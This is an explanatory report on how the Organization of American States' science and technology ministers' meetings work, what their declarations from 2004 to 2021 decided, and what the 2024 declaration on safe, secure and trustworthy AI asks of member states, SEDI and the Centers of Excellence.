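# The science and technology ministers' meetings of the Organization of American States and their declaration on artificial intelligence

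## How the ministers' meetings and their committee work

The Organization of American States (OAS) is the intergovernmental organisation of the countries of the Americas, based in Washington, D.C. It dates from 1948 and works on democracy, human rights, security and development. Its development work includes meetings of ministers from the member states, organised by subject. The science and technology ministers have met seven times since 2004 to agree on common aims. Their seventh meeting, in December 2024, dealt with artificial intelligence and produced a declaration and a plan of action that lists activities for carrying out the declaration.

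The ministers' meeting is formally called the Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology, abbreviated REMCYT from the Spanish. The meetings are numbered with Roman numerals, so VII REMCYT is the 2024 meeting. They are held years apart, and the Inter-American Committee on Science and Technology, or COMCYT (in Spanish a *Comisión*), is a standing body that follows up on the ministers' decisions between meetings.

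The ministers' meetings and their committee belong to the Inter-American Council for Integral Development (CIDI), the OAS council on economic and social development. All member states sit on CIDI, and according to the OAS's *About the Inter-American Council for Integral Development*, it answers directly to the General Assembly, the yearly session of the whole organisation. The member states created CIDI by amending the OAS Charter in 1993. It first met in Panama in June 1996 and replaced two older councils, one for economic and social affairs and one for education, science and culture. CIDI's own chair changes every six months, according to the OAS's *reuniones ordinarias especiales* page, so much of the continuity comes from the staff of the Executive Secretariat for Integral Development (SEDI), who support the meetings, run the projects and follow up on mandates (instructions from the member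 states).

### From a host's offer to a draft

In June 2017 the General Assembly put all the ministerial meetings under CIDI on a three-year cycle. Its resolution AG/RES. 2904, in the OAS's *Declaración y Resoluciones Aprobadas por la Asamblea General* (2017), scheduled a science ministers' meeting for 2017, another for 2020 and one COMCYT meeting in between, but the sixth ministers' meeting took place in 2021 and the seventh in 2024. The calendar includes only as many meetings as the regular budget can pay for, and the Assembly told the secretariat to warn CIDI promptly if the money ran short. According to the OAS's *Sectoral and Ministerial Meetings*, the cycle comes with guidelines on the format of the meetings, who takes part, and how to prepare agendas and working documents.

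A cycle normally starts with a member state's offer to host. The fifth meeting left a clear paper trail. Colombia made the offer, and in 2016 the General Assembly accepted it and told CIDI to convene the meeting and assign the money. CIDI then convened the ministers in Medellín by its resolution CIDI/RES. 318 of 2017, which also carried the theme. (The dates need care: the Assembly's calendar has 1–2 November 2017, while the paragraph that urges ministers to attend has 2–3 November.)

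A meeting can also go ahead without a host country. The OAS's *Declaraciones y resoluciones aprobadas por la Asamblea General* (2024) includes the General Assembly's June 2024 list of accepted offers to host meetings, which covers labour, tourism, education, social development and ports but not science and technology. The science and technology ministers met that December at OAS headquarters.

Next, the secretariat and the national delegations work on the theme and the draft text in a preparatory meeting. The 2008 preparatory meeting was held in Washington on 29 and 30 July, three months before the ministers met in Mexico City. Mexico, as host, had already supplied a concept paper. For 2024, the OAS's *VII Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology* (2024) provides a white paper (a background study for the discussion), an annotated agenda and a report of the preparatory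 meeting, which is the natural place to look for what the delegations settled before the ministers arrived. The agenda is available in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French, but the white paper and the report are available only in English and Spanish.

### Adoption, revision and election

The draft becomes the ministers' text when the plenary, the full session of all delegations, adopts it. It then receives a code, which readers use to find and cite it. The code lists, in order, the organ, the meeting, the type of document with its serial number, and the year.

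| Code | Reading |
|---|---|
| CIDI/REMCYT-VI/DEC.1/21 | CIDI; sixth science ministers' meeting; declaration no. 1; 2021 |
| CIDI/REMCYT-II/RP/doc.5/08 | CIDI; second science ministers' meeting; preparatory meeting (*reunión preparatoria*); document no. 5; 2008 |
| CIDI/RES. 318 (LXVIII-O/17) | CIDI resolution no. 318; 68th regular session (O for *ordinaria*); 2017 |
| AG/RES. 3013 (LIV-O/24) | General Assembly resolution no. 3013; 54th regular session; 2024 |

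The endings "rev." and "add." mark a revision and an addendum. A "rev." often means that the Style Committee has finished reviewing the wording, which it does after an OAS text is adopted. The education ministers adopted their agenda on 10 February 2017, but the cover of the revised version, the OAS's *Agenda Educativa Interamericana* (2017), is dated 7 February 2018. Revising the General Assembly's resolutions of June 2017 took three months. Until the revision is ready, a provisional text circulates, and it can contain errors. The provisional Spanish volume of June 2024, for example, has *consiente* ("consents") where the drafters clearly meant *consciente* ("aware"). Two versions of one declaration may therefore differ in wording without any new decision by the ministers, and the latest revision is the one to quote.

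The ministers also elect the officers of COMCYT, a chair and two vice-chairs. Countries submit candidacies by diplomatic note. For the 2024 election, Peru's permanent mission to the OAS sent a note for the chair, and Honduras's mission sent one for a vice-chair. Both notes are among the meeting's documents.

Colombia became chair of the committee at the Medellín meeting in November 2017, with Peru and Jamaica as vice-chairs. Jamaica chaired it for 2022–2024. Peru is chair for 2024–2027, with Costa Rica and Honduras as vice-chairs. The committee's web page still lists the 2017 officers.

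### COMCYT between meetings

According to the OAS's page *Inter-American Committee on Science and Technology (COMCyT)*, COMCYT helps define and carry out OAS policy on cooperation in science, technology and innovation, and its goal is to "coordinate, provide follow-up and evaluate" the organisation's activities in the field. The OAS's *Inter-American Committees* describes the members as policy-making and technical officials whom each government accredits. A technical secretariat inside the OAS does the daily work. It was called the Department of Science and Technology in 2008 and appears on the committee's page as the Office of Science and Technology. For the 2024 ministers' meeting, the contact was the Competitiveness, Innovation and Technology Section of the Department of Economic Development.

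Since May 2018, COMCYT has shared one set of rules of procedure with the committees on education, culture, social development, sustainable development and tourism. A second set governs the ministers' meetings. The OAS's *CIDI Normative Documents* lists both under resolution CIDI/RES. 328. The common rules cover how the committee functions, including quorum and voting. The committee held its fifth regular meeting in September 2007, its sixth in September 2010 and its eighth in November 2013, and the 2017 cycle provides for one committee meeting between two ministers' meetings. Because it meets so seldom, the committee can take stock and set a direction but can hardly supervise projects, so SEDI and the working groups have to keep the work going between meetings.

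*Science and technology meeting*, a brief OAS article by Ochoa, describes how the 2010 meeting followed up on the declaration and plan of action that the ministers had adopted in Mexico two years earlier. The member states presented national reports on their efforts to strengthen science, technology, engineering and innovation. This was a mild form of evaluation, since each government reported on its own work.

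The 2013 meeting looked more like a conference. According to ECPA (2013), the news page of the Energy and Climate Partnership of the Americas, OAS Assistant Secretary General Albert Ramdin told the meeting that Latin America and the Caribbean spent 0.78 percent of GDP on research and development, compared with 3.4 percent in Japan and Sweden. The session also included a call for member states to invest more, and the partnership's project manager presented a new initiative on measurement standards.

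In 2016 the General Assembly tried to tighten follow-up by asking CIDI to include a planning meeting in every ministerial process, where the authorities would draw up a timetable for carrying out what the ministers had agreed. The other means of follow-up is working groups under COMCYT, and the 2024 meeting set up two for artificial intelligence.

### What a declaration can and cannot do

A declaration of the ministers creates no legal duty for any state. A treaty such as the American Convention on Human Rights, which the General Assembly still regularly urges members to ratify, binds the states that ratify it. The ministers adopt a declaration without ratification, and no parliament has to approve it or change a law because of it. According to an OAS text on the education ministers, CIDI's ministerial meetings "make recommendations on hemispheric priorities".

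When the General Assembly takes up development matters, it "urges" or "encourages" the member states, but it "instructs" SEDI. Only the staff receive orders, and many resolutions end by making their execution subject to the financial resources available. It therefore helps to check first whom each paragraph of a declaration addresses and which verb it uses.

The texts still have effects, mostly inside the OAS. One is that they give the secretariat a basis for its work. In 2023 the General Assembly decided that earlier mandates on development, including those from CIDI's sectoral meetings, remain in full force, so SEDI can cite a ministers' text as its authority for a project years after the meeting.

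They also help find money and partners. The clearest case is the education ministers' meeting of 2017, where the new education agenda came with an announcement of at least one million dollars from the OAS's own Development Cooperation Fund to support it. The General Assembly was less specific for science and technology, encouraging member states in June 2024 to help identify partners for the OAS Youth Academy on Transformative Technologies, a training programme the OAS had launched at the sixth ministers' meeting. An appeal like this gives the staff a reason to approach donors.

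Once governments have accepted a phrase, diplomats can reuse it in other documents without reopening the argument. The General Assembly's resolution AG/RES. 3013 of June 2024 encourages the use of science and technology for development "in accordance with" the declaration that the science ministers adopted in 2021, which it cites by its code. The ministers also take up phrases from the Assembly. The resolution's next paragraph speaks of artificial intelligence that is *segura, protegida y confiable*, and six months later the ministers put "safe, secure and trustworthy" into the title of their own declaration. Wording also passes between the ministers and the Summits of the Americas, where the heads of state and government meet, because the summits give the ministers mandates and the ministers send back recommendations.

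Governments treat such wording as a commitment of sorts, which is why they sometimes disown it. In 2017 Venezuela, which was then leaving the OAS, added footnotes to several General Assembly resolutions stating that it accepted no commitment or mandate in them because it had not taken part in the negotiations.

### Civil society and observer states

Organisations from outside government can register with the OAS under guidelines from 1999 and take part in its activities, but the member states make the decisions. In September 2007, COMCYT recommended civil society participation. The technical secretariat then held a consultation before the second science ministers' meeting. It began with an online forum from 30 June to 22 July 2008, with separate strands for academia, gender and business, followed by a round table in Washington on 28 July. Microsoft and the Young Americas Business Trust co-sponsored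 the round table, and Mexico's concept paper served as the starting point.

The OAS's *Consulta con la sociedad civil sobre la Segunda Reunión de Ministros* (2008) names 24 participating organisations and uses the term "civil society" very broadly. The list includes academies of science, an indigenous peoples' association from the Peruvian Amazon, several universities and the US National Institutes of Health, a government agency. The round table agreed on 32 recommendations, which went to the delegations at the preparatory meeting that opened the next day. The ministers would not meet until October, so the recommendations could still influence the draft, but the delegations had almost no time to read them. The delegations were obliged only to consider the proposals.

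Participants in the gender strand criticised the concept paper for dealing with women and indigenous communities under one heading, as though women were a minority. Those in the academic strand said there were already enough declarations and plans of action. They asked the OAS to compile those of the past decade in a full report and to form a group that would help organisations put them into practice. Round table participants wanted closer monitoring of the ministers' mandates, with indicators comparable across the region. The national reports that COMCYT heard in 2010 only partly met this last request, because each country described itself separately and the reports did not provide a comparison.

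The OAS admits countries from outside the Americas as Permanent Observers, which have a smaller role than member states. The United Kingdom has been one since 1995. The OAS's model rules for specialized conferences, which are a different kind of meeting from REMCYT, let observers attend the opening session, public plenaries and public committee meetings, as well as closed committee meetings if the chair invites them. Some observers take a more active part. In 2024, for example, the General Assembly accepted Armenia's offer to host a special edition of the OAS's competitiveness exchange. Permanent Observers attended the science ministers' meeting that December, along with academics, AI companies and the heads of research centres from the OAS's network.

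## What the first six meetings decided, 2004 to 2021

At their first meeting, in 2004, the ministers mainly wanted every country to have a working science policy. By 2015 they were discussing how innovation could reach poor and rural communities. In 2021 they turned to "transformative technologies", the OAS's term for technologies such as blockchain, robotics and biotechnology. Artificial intelligence seems to have first come up at that meeting, as one of these technologies.

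| Meeting | Subject | Text | Date or number to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2004 | Science for economic and social development | Declaration and Plan of Action of Lima | National science policies in all member states by 2007 |
| Mexico City, October 2008 | Science, technology, engineering and innovation | Declaration and plan of action | COMCYT follow-up in 2010 |
| Panama City, November 2011 | Competitiveness and prosperity | Plan of Action of Panama | Plan for 2012–2016, vision for 2025 |
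| Guatemala City, March 2015 | Inclusive innovation | Plan of Action of Guatemala | Plan for 2016–2020 |
| Medellín, November 2017 | Science and technology as "pillars of transformation" | Declaration of Medellín | No headline target |
| Online, with Jamaica, December 2021 | Transformative technologies | Declaration of Jamaica | 10,000 young people by 2024 |

### Lima, Mexico City and Panama: science policy and competitiveness

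Science ministers of the Americas had met before, most recently in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1996, but the Lima meeting was their first under CIDI. The secretariat's preparations included four workshops, held in Buenos Aires, Quito, Rio de Janeiro and Kingston between November 2003 and March 2004. According to the OAS's *Ciencia, Tecnología, Ingeniería e Innovación para el Desarrollo* (2005), 86 experts from 16 member states took part. The workshops covered competitiveness, scientific development, social development and the popularisation of science.

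This preparatory work included the argument that a country needs a national measurement system to export, because firms compete on the quality of their products and need good measurement to meet international specifications. Seven years later, this idea became one of the four pillars of the Panama plan.

Luigi Einaudi, then acting Secretary General of the OAS, opened the Lima meeting. As *Linking science and development* recounts, he called for a concerted effort to bridge the technological divide, raise competitiveness and reduce poverty. The ministers adopted their declaration on 12 November 2004. Most of its sixteen commitments are to "promote" or "encourage" something, but the OAS's *Declaración de Lima* (2004) includes three that an outsider could check:

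- By 2007, all member states would adopt effective national policies on science, technology, engineering and innovation, integrated with their economic and social policies.
- The ministers would support a new OAS information programme, with a network of indicators and scientific databases, so that governments could measure the effects of their policies.
- They would support annual meetings of science and technology commissions to follow up on the declaration.

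The results were limited. There seems to be no public count of how many states had a policy by 2007, and the word "effective" would have made counting difficult. In 2008, participants in the civil society round table were still asking for indicators that could be compared across the region. The meetings were not annual, at least if COMCYT is the measure. It held its fourth regular meeting in April 2004, before Lima, and took nineteen years to hold six more, reaching its tenth in 2023.

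The ministers also promised sustained growth in research investment. They set no target or baseline, so the promise cannot be checked against the 0.78 percent of GDP that the OAS reported for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2013. The Lima text does not mention artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is saying that the ministers wanted a workforce trained in information and communication technology.

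There is less record of what followed from the Mexico City declaration and plan of action. Ochoa describes national reports from 2010, and the ministers were to compare experiences again in Panama, according to the OAS announcement of that meeting. There seems to be no public list of which commitments the governments met.

In Panama City, on 17 and 18 November 2011, the theme was "Translational Science, Technology and Innovation: Knowledge for Competitiveness and Prosperity". (Translational science is research that aims to turn findings into something usable.) The countries adopted a Plan of Action for 2012–2016 with four pillars, each with a working group:

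- innovation;
- education and training;
- national quality infrastructure, meaning the institutions for measurement, standards and testing;
- technological development.

Mexico led the group on innovation, Argentina the one on education and Canada the one on quality infrastructure. This was a change from Lima, because each of these subjects now had a named country responsible for it that could be asked what had happened.

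The ministers also had a longer-term document to consider. Its full title, given on the OAS's *Vision 20/25* page, refers to cooperation for "competitiveness and prosperity in a knowledge economy". According to a headline on the OAS's *Press* page for the meeting, member states had committed themselves to advance science, technology and innovation by 2025. That year has passed, and no assessment appears to have been published.

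### Guatemala and Medellín: inclusive innovation

The fourth meeting took place in Guatemala City on 10 and 11 March 2015, and its theme was inclusive innovation as a key to reducing inequality and raising productivity. According to the OAS's *Fourth Meeting of Minister of Science and Technology of the Americas* (2015), the new Plan of Action for 2016–2020 kept Panama's four pillars and their working groups. The ministers added issues for all four groups to consider, among them inclusive innovation, women's participation and leadership, and work with companies, universities and communities. Guatemala's minister, Armando Pokus, wanted more technology and knowledge to reach rural areas, so that development would spread beyond the cities.

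The ministers also recommended that the heads of state and government, who met at the Summit of the Americas in Panama a month later, coordinate efforts towards universal broadband access and create better conditions for public and private investment in research. Universal access is a clear standard, but the recommendation, as the OAS reported it, set no deadline for meeting it. Six years later the ministers again called for "connectivity for all".

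The fifth meeting, in Medellín, partly returned to the older subject. RedCLARA's *OAS countries agree to accelerate technological development in the Americas* and two other notices give the dates as 2 and 3 November 2017, which settles the discrepancy in the General Assembly's resolution. The OAS organised the meeting with COLCIENCIAS, Colombia's science agency. The theme, "Science, Technology and Innovation as Pillars of Transformation in the Americas", also became the title of the Declaration of Medellín.

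*Fifth Meeting of Ministers & High Level Authorities of Science and Technology*, an announcement by the International Federation of Engineering Education Societies (IFEES), describes the main objective as a hemispheric cooperation agenda. Inclusive innovation stayed on the programme, but *Key role for Ruta N at meeting*, from the science park association IASP, lists it alongside productivity, exports and competitiveness, themes that would also have suited the Lima meeting. The central agreement was to accelerate the region's technological development, but it set no baseline or rate by which to judge whether that happened.

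### The Declaration of Jamaica

The sixth meeting took place online on 7 and 8 December 2021, with Jamaica as co-organiser and 31 member states attending. The OAS listed seven sub-themes in advance. The first was resilience and recovery from COVID-19, and others included young people's skills, the digital divide, small businesses and the use of technology foresight in public policy.

None of the seven named artificial intelligence, but the OAS list of meeting documents includes a presentation on AI in Latin America and the Caribbean by Omar Costilla-Reyes, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This appears to be the earliest paper on the subject at a ministers' meeting. The list also includes presentations on blockchain and on biomimicry, the copying of designs from nature.

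The ministers adopted the Declaration of Jamaica on 8 December as their framework for cooperation in 2022–2024. (Readers searching for it should use its code, CIDI/REMCYT-VI/DEC.1/21, because the title varies. The 2021 version has "Transformative Science and Technologies", while the ministers' 2024 declaration cites it as "Science and Transformative Technologies".)

Caribmagplus' *OAS Ministers and High Authorities on Science and Technology Make New Commitments* (2021), which carries the OAS press release, quotes the ministers' call for closer regional cooperation to connect everyone in the Americas and close the gaps that the pandemic had widened. They singled out young people, women, and rural, remote and indigenous communities. In Guatemala, broadband had been a recommendation to the heads of state. This time the ministers included it in their own declaration and tied it to particular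 groups, though the passage has no coverage figure or deadline.

Skills were the second concern, and the only one for which the meeting produced a programme, the Youth Academy. Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, told the ministers that the region had to invest faster in "the markets and jobs of tomorrow", according to SFLCN's *Jamaica's PM Urges Speeding Up Investment in the Markets and Jobs*. He promised Jamaica six new academies for science, technology, engineering, the arts and mathematics.

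The passages on democratic values and misuse matter most for what came later, because the ministers quoted them in the preamble to their AI declaration, the OAS's *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024). In the first, they want their countries to cooperate on new technologies to "reinforce our shared democratic values", including human rights, and they favour "compatible standards and regulation". In the second, they want to address the misuse of technology, protect societies from "information manipulation and interference", and promote secure and sustainable digital connections between countries.

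At Lima the ministers had treated technology almost entirely as something their countries had too little of. In 2021 they took the new step of also treating it as something that could do harm, and suggested that common rules might help. But they only "recognized the importance of continuing to" cooperate on these matters, which implies that they were already cooperating and assigns no task to anyone. The passages are evidence of agreed language, but they contain almost nothing that can be checked. There is more to check in the case of the academy and the research centres.

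### The Youth Academy and its 10,000 young people

Daryl Vaz, Jamaica's science minister and the chair of the meeting, announced the academy on 7 December. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *100,000 youth to receive ICT training through OAS initiative* (2021), it was to train 10,000 young people across the Americas by 2024 and 100,000 by 2026, in subjects including blockchain, robotics, artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Its main priority was women and girls from rural, indigenous and underserved communities. The first programme, on augmented reality, was a partnership with Meta and was to start in January 2022.

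Whether the academy met its first target depends on how the target is defined. Kim Osborne, who headed SEDI at the time, spoke of reaching 10,000 young people, and Vaz spoke of training them. In the 2024 declaration, the ministers recalled a goal of equipping 10,000 with the skills and credentials to get jobs in transformative technologies. A person who signs up for a course but never opens it would count under the loosest reading of Osborne's version but not under the ministers' version.

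A version of the OAS's results list that was online by July 2024 includes an undated count of "25,000+ participants enrolled". That is two and a half times the first target, so on the loosest reading of its goal, the academy had passed it before the deadline.

On the stricter readings, the answer is unknown because the entry does not show how many participants finished a course, earned a certificate or found work. It also gives no breakdown by sex, age or place, so nobody can tell whether the priority groups benefited. It is not even certain that the participants were young, because the Government of Saint Lucia's *OAS Youth Academy* (2024) notice invited "all interested persons" to register when the academy added free courses on artificial intelligence with the software company MathWorks in June 2024.

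If 10,000 people gained a credential, two in five of those enrolled must have completed a course, which would be a high rate for free online teaching. MathWorks issues a certificate to everyone who completes one of its courses, so a count of certificates probably exists and would be the simplest way to check the figure.

The ministers met in December 2024, the month the first target fell due. They repeated the goal in their preamble without saying whether it had been met, and left out the second target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The 2024 enrolment figure is a quarter of that, and the OAS does not appear to have published a newer one.

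### Prospecta Americas and the Centers of Excellence

The research centres grew out of Prospecta Americas, an OAS network for technology foresight, which means studying where technologies are heading so that governments can prepare. *Mini Trip Report* (2019), by the international futures research group the Millennium Project, shows the plan at an early stage. The group had signed a memorandum to help the OAS build a foresight system, and it gave the opening keynote in Lima that October at the invitation of the OAS and Peru's science council. The OAS says more than 25,000 experts took part in the launch on site and online, presumably including a very broad online audience. In October 2021, two months before the ministers took up AI, the network held online sessions on blockchain and AI, led by the Mexican state of Hidalgo.

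At the 2021 meeting, the ministers decided to develop a network of Centers of Excellence to map trends, share data and inform policy. The OAS announced the first two centers at the meeting, and both hosts gave presentations. The ministers thanked seven centers in their 2024 declaration.

| Centre | Field | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Hidalgo, Mexico (COEBH) | Blockchain: shared digital records that are hard to alter | 2021 |
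| Universidad Simón Bolívar, Barranquilla, Colombia (AudacIA) | Robotics and artificial intelligence | 2021 |
| National Center for Artificial Intelligence, Chile (CENIA) | Artificial intelligence | 2024 |
| Córdoba, Argentina | Technologies for the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them | 2024 |
| Lima, Peru (CEMAT) | Advanced materials and nanotechnology | 2024 |
| Panama | Biotechnology and health sciences | 2024 |
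| University of São Paulo, Brazil | Ocean technologies | 2024 |

The number of centres did grow from two to seven, but someone adding up the announcements could easily count Panama three times. According to Roadblock Radio's *OAS – Panama designate INDICASAT as Center of Excellence*, the OAS and Panama's science secretariat signed the agreement designating the Panamanian institute, INDICASAT, only in 2026, which brought the number of "confirmed" centres to seven. The ministers had therefore thanked at least one centre before its formal designation. A recognition ceremony followed on 30 October 2026, according to *OEA reconoce a instituto de investigaciones científicas de Panamá como centro regional*, a notice from Panama's foreign ministry (Dominguez, 2026).

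INDICASAT also has the most detailed assignment, which is to carry out research, foresight studies and modelling on biodiversity, health sciences and bioprospecting (the search for useful substances in nature). For the network as a whole, the same report lists training programmes, work on shared regional problems, and studies and data for policymakers.

There is no published case of the work of a centre in the network changing a policy. The OAS results list for Prospecta Americas records twelve specialised workshops, a field visit in Hidalgo, the inauguration of the Hidalgo and Barranquilla centres, and a seminar in Pachuca, Hidalgo's capital, in May 2022. It includes no foresight study that a government used, and no law or strategy that drew on one.

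Some of the centres may well advise their own governments, but Chile's is a national institute and could do so without the OAS. Crediting the network would require work that its members produced together or for another country, such as a joint study that a ministry then cited.

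## What the 2024 declaration on artificial intelligence asks, and of whom

Artificial intelligence was one of several technologies on the ministers' programme in 2021, and by December 2024 it was the only subject. In between, the heads of state, COMCYT and the General Assembly had all taken it up.

### How AI became the theme

On 9 June 2022, at the Ninth Summit of the Americas in Los Angeles, the heads of state and government adopted a Regional Agenda for Digital Transformation. According to Access Partnership's *The Summit of the Americas 2022* (2022), this was the first summit with digital transformation as a key pillar. *Regional Agenda for Digital Transformation*, a notice from the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA), lists the agenda's four areas as connectivity, digital government, cybersecurity, and economic growth. AI appears within a commitment on transparency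 and open data rather than as a separate area. There, the leaders promised to promote the "responsible and ethical development and use of artificial intelligence systems", a passage the science ministers quoted two and a half years later.

In 2023 COMCYT held its tenth meeting, and the OAS hosted two policy dialogues on AI. Officials, technology executives and researchers from 26 member states took part. The ministers recalled in the preamble to the OAS declaration that these participants saw an urgent need for regional guidelines on deploying AI. Little other public record of these meetings seems to exist, so it is hard to tell what each participant wanted.

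The General Assembly followed in June 2024 with paragraph 8 of its resolution AG/RES. 3013. The ministers cite this paragraph as their mandate but paraphrase it loosely. In their preamble, they write that the member states "decided" to engage in dialogue on AI and share good practices, but the verb in the Spanish text of the resolution is *instar*, "to urge". They also leave out the paragraph's opening, on helping countries acquire skills and technology through voluntary transfer. The resolution itself is therefore the better source for the mandate. It contains no instruction for the science ministers to devote a meeting to AI.

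The Assembly also took up AI as a security issue. It asked its Committee on Hemispheric Security to hold a special meeting on the subject during 2025 and asked the OAS security secretariat for a study of AI in crime prevention and border control. The ministers mention both requests in their preamble, but neither is a task for them.

### The Washington meeting

More than 150 people attended the meeting on 12 and 13 December, according to the OAS (2024) press release. The OAS page for the meeting lists five discussion topics: model frameworks, dialogue between sectors, the role of private companies, skills and institutions, and cooperation in research. All five appear in the declaration, so the delegations had probably settled its outline before they arrived.

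For the first time, the meeting brought together people from all four of the organisation's fields of work: democracy, human rights, development and security. Paragraph 5 of the declaration likewise recommends that SEDI work with the other OAS bodies.

Parliamentarians had a small part in the meeting. ParlAmericas (2024), the network of parliaments of the Americas, sent Rodrigo Goñi, a member of Uruguay's Chamber of Representatives and chair of its Committee on the Future. In the session on regulatory frameworks, he argued for including parliaments in the debate on AI and for laws that make the technology's limits clear while promoting innovation.

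His point matters because in many countries only a parliament could turn a model framework into law. Yet the operative paragraphs mention parliamentarians just once, as one of the audiences for research by the Centers of Excellence. On 26 March 2025, a delegation from the network met the member states' permanent representatives at OAS headquarters as part of an effort to give parliaments a regular role in the inter-American system, according to a document in the gazette of Mexico's Cámara de Diputados (2025).

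The ministers adopted the declaration on 13 December, at their tenth plenary session. The English text on the Digital Watch website carries the note "subject to revision by the Style Committee", so its wording may differ slightly from a final version.

### The twenty operative paragraphs

The declaration opens with a long preamble that gives reasons and background. Only the operative paragraphs that follow, numbered 1 to 20, set out what should happen next.

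| No. | Addressee | Verb | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member states | urge | Work towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 2 | The ministers | commit | Define and implement an Inter-American AI agenda |
| 3 | Member states | recommend | Engage in developing model governance frameworks |
| 4 | Member states | encourage | Share information for the model frameworks |
| 5 | SEDI | recommend | Work with other OAS bodies |
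| 6 | SEDI | recommend | Bring officials, companies and civil society together |
| 7 | Member states | urge | Foster public-private partnerships |
| 8 | SEDI | recommend | Talk to experts and secure training for policymakers |
| 9 | Member states and partners | encourage | Add courses and participants to the Youth Academy |
| 10 | The ministers | strengthen and expand | The network of Centers of Excellence |
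| 11 | Centers of Excellence | encourage | Do research that informs decisions |
| 12 | Member states | urge | Support training on measurement, intellectual property and risk management |
| 13 | Member states | encourage | Share good practices on digital literacy; assess the effects of AI |
| 14 | The ministers | establish | Two working groups under COMCYT |
| 15 | Member states | encourage | Provide staff, money and technical resources |
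| 16 | The ministers | engage | Collaborate with observer states and partners |
| 17 | SEDI | request | Coordinate with regional organisations and development banks |
| 18–20 | Jamaica, Chile, Peru and the centers | acknowledge, thank | None |

Eight paragraphs address the member states, four address SEDI and one addresses the Centers of Excellence. In another four the ministers commit themselves, and the last three contain only acknowledgements and thanks. (Paragraph 10 has a second addressee, since the ministers also encourage member and observer states to add new centers.)

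The declaration's verbs differ in strength, though by diplomatic usage and not by law. "Establish" is the strongest because it creates something as soon as the declaration is adopted. "Commit" is a promise. With "strengthen" and "engage", the ministers state an intention that they can satisfy with quite modest efforts. They use "urge" and "request" to press others to act. "Recommend" leaves more of the decision to the addressee, and "encourage" is the mildest.

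Sorted by the strength of its verbs, the declaration looks less demanding than its title suggests. The two strongest verbs apply to things the ministers do together, which require little of each government. For actions that governments would have to take at home, the ministers urge three times, recommend once and encourage four times. Paragraph 15, among the mildest, encourages states to "make the necessary efforts" to fund the work, "according to available resources".

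The paragraphs on SEDI are also mildly worded. The General Assembly usually instructs SEDI, but here the ministers recommend three things and request one. If the Assembly later turned one of these recommendations into an instruction, it would be significantly stronger. Readers can check for this in the Assembly's yearly resolution on development.

A paragraph with a weak verb can still be easy to check. In paragraph 9 the ministers only encourage, but a reader can measure the Youth Academy's growth against the OAS's enrolment count from before the meeting. For paragraph 10, the reader can start from the seven centers that the ministers thank in paragraph 19.

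### Testing a paragraph: 2, 3 and 14

In paragraph 2 the ministers commit to drawing up an Inter-American AI agenda, with actions that mark out "a clear path forward", and to putting it into effect. To keep the first commitment, they or COMCYT would have to publish a document that they present as the agenda and that lists actions. A speech or a conference programme would not be enough. A stricter reader would also expect to see who is responsible for each action. The second commitment requires evidence that somebody carried the actions out, such as a progress report on each one.

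The ministers have no deadline for the agenda, but their eighth meeting would be a natural time to check whether they have produced one. A three-year cycle would put that meeting in 2027, the year the COMCYT officers' terms end. If the ministers still have no agenda by then, it would be fair to say they have not kept their promise.

In paragraph 3, the ministers recommend that member states "engage in the development" of model frameworks, which are templates that each country may choose to adapt and adopt. Under a literal reading, a government complies by sending an expert to a drafting session, even if no draft ever appears. But the ministers also describe the frameworks as instruments that countries can adopt, which requires a finished text. A sensible test is therefore whether there is a published framework that several governments demonstrably helped to write. A national law or strategy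 that draws on it would be a further success, best shown by a citation or closely matching provisions.

The OAS has produced something similar. *Open regional public consultation* presents its inter-American guidelines on data governance and AI, which cover twelve areas. Three regional working groups developed them month by month over a year, using concept notes, discussions and peer review, and then put the final draft out for public consultation. This gives an idea of the work involved. The guidelines do not count towards paragraph 3 because they came from the OAS department for public management and its network on digital government, under a different mandate. The science ministers could still build on them, since in paragraph 4 they ask states to seek synergies with other regional initiatives.

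Paragraph 14 is the easiest to fulfil on paper because it establishes the two groups it calls for. Working Group 1 covers governance, regulatory and institutional models, and Working Group 2 covers a framework for regional cooperation. The OAS lists both among the results of the meeting. But the ministers set them up "to contribute to the implementation" of the declaration and the plan, so the paragraph is fulfilled in practice only if each group has a chair and participating countries, has met, and has published some work. Unlike the Panama plan of 2011, the declaration names no lead country for either group.

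### "Safe, secure, and trustworthy"

The ministers do not explain "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". In ordinary usage, a safe system does not harm people, a secure one withstands attack, and a trustworthy one gives people good reason to rely on it. The three words had already appeared together in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. The title of the ministers' declaration uses the same phrase, with "Deployment" in place of "Use".

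The phrase had also entered United Nations texts by then. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which is about using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. It used the words again that year in resolution 78/311, UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. (Readers who search in Spanish need two versions. The UN's translators wrote *seguros y fiables*, since *seguro* covers both "safe" and "secure", while the OAS has *segura, protegida y confiable*.)

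Unlike the OAS text, UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 explains the phrase. It limits the phrase to non-military systems and applies it to their whole life cycle, from the stage before design to withdrawal from service. It also lists qualities of such systems, including that they are explainable, inclusive and reliable, preserve privacy, and respect human rights and international law. The list is general, but a reader can assess a system against it. The OAS ministers adopted the phrase without the list and do not cite the resolution.

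The American order was rescinded after the change of president in January 2025. In February, Assured (2025) called it "now-rescinded" and described it as an "aggressive approach to AI regulation". On 23 January, six weeks after the ministers' meeting, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It led to an AI Action Plan that begins with innovation and removing regulations that hinder it, according to Chambers' *Summary of the America's AI Action Plan*.

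The OAS declaration stands until the ministers replace it, but these developments changed the politics around it. The United States had helped to launch the work, and its government now had other priorities.

### What the ministers left out

The declaration does not define AI, so a government could report almost any software project as progress, or leave out a system that its neighbour would include. The ministers also set no deadlines. The only future date in the text is for a special meeting in 2025, which is the responsibility of a separate body, the security committee.

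The declaration has no budget either. The largest sum announced at the meeting seems to have been a US government grant of over $1.1 million for a separate project on AI policy frameworks (U.S. Mission to the OAS, 2024).

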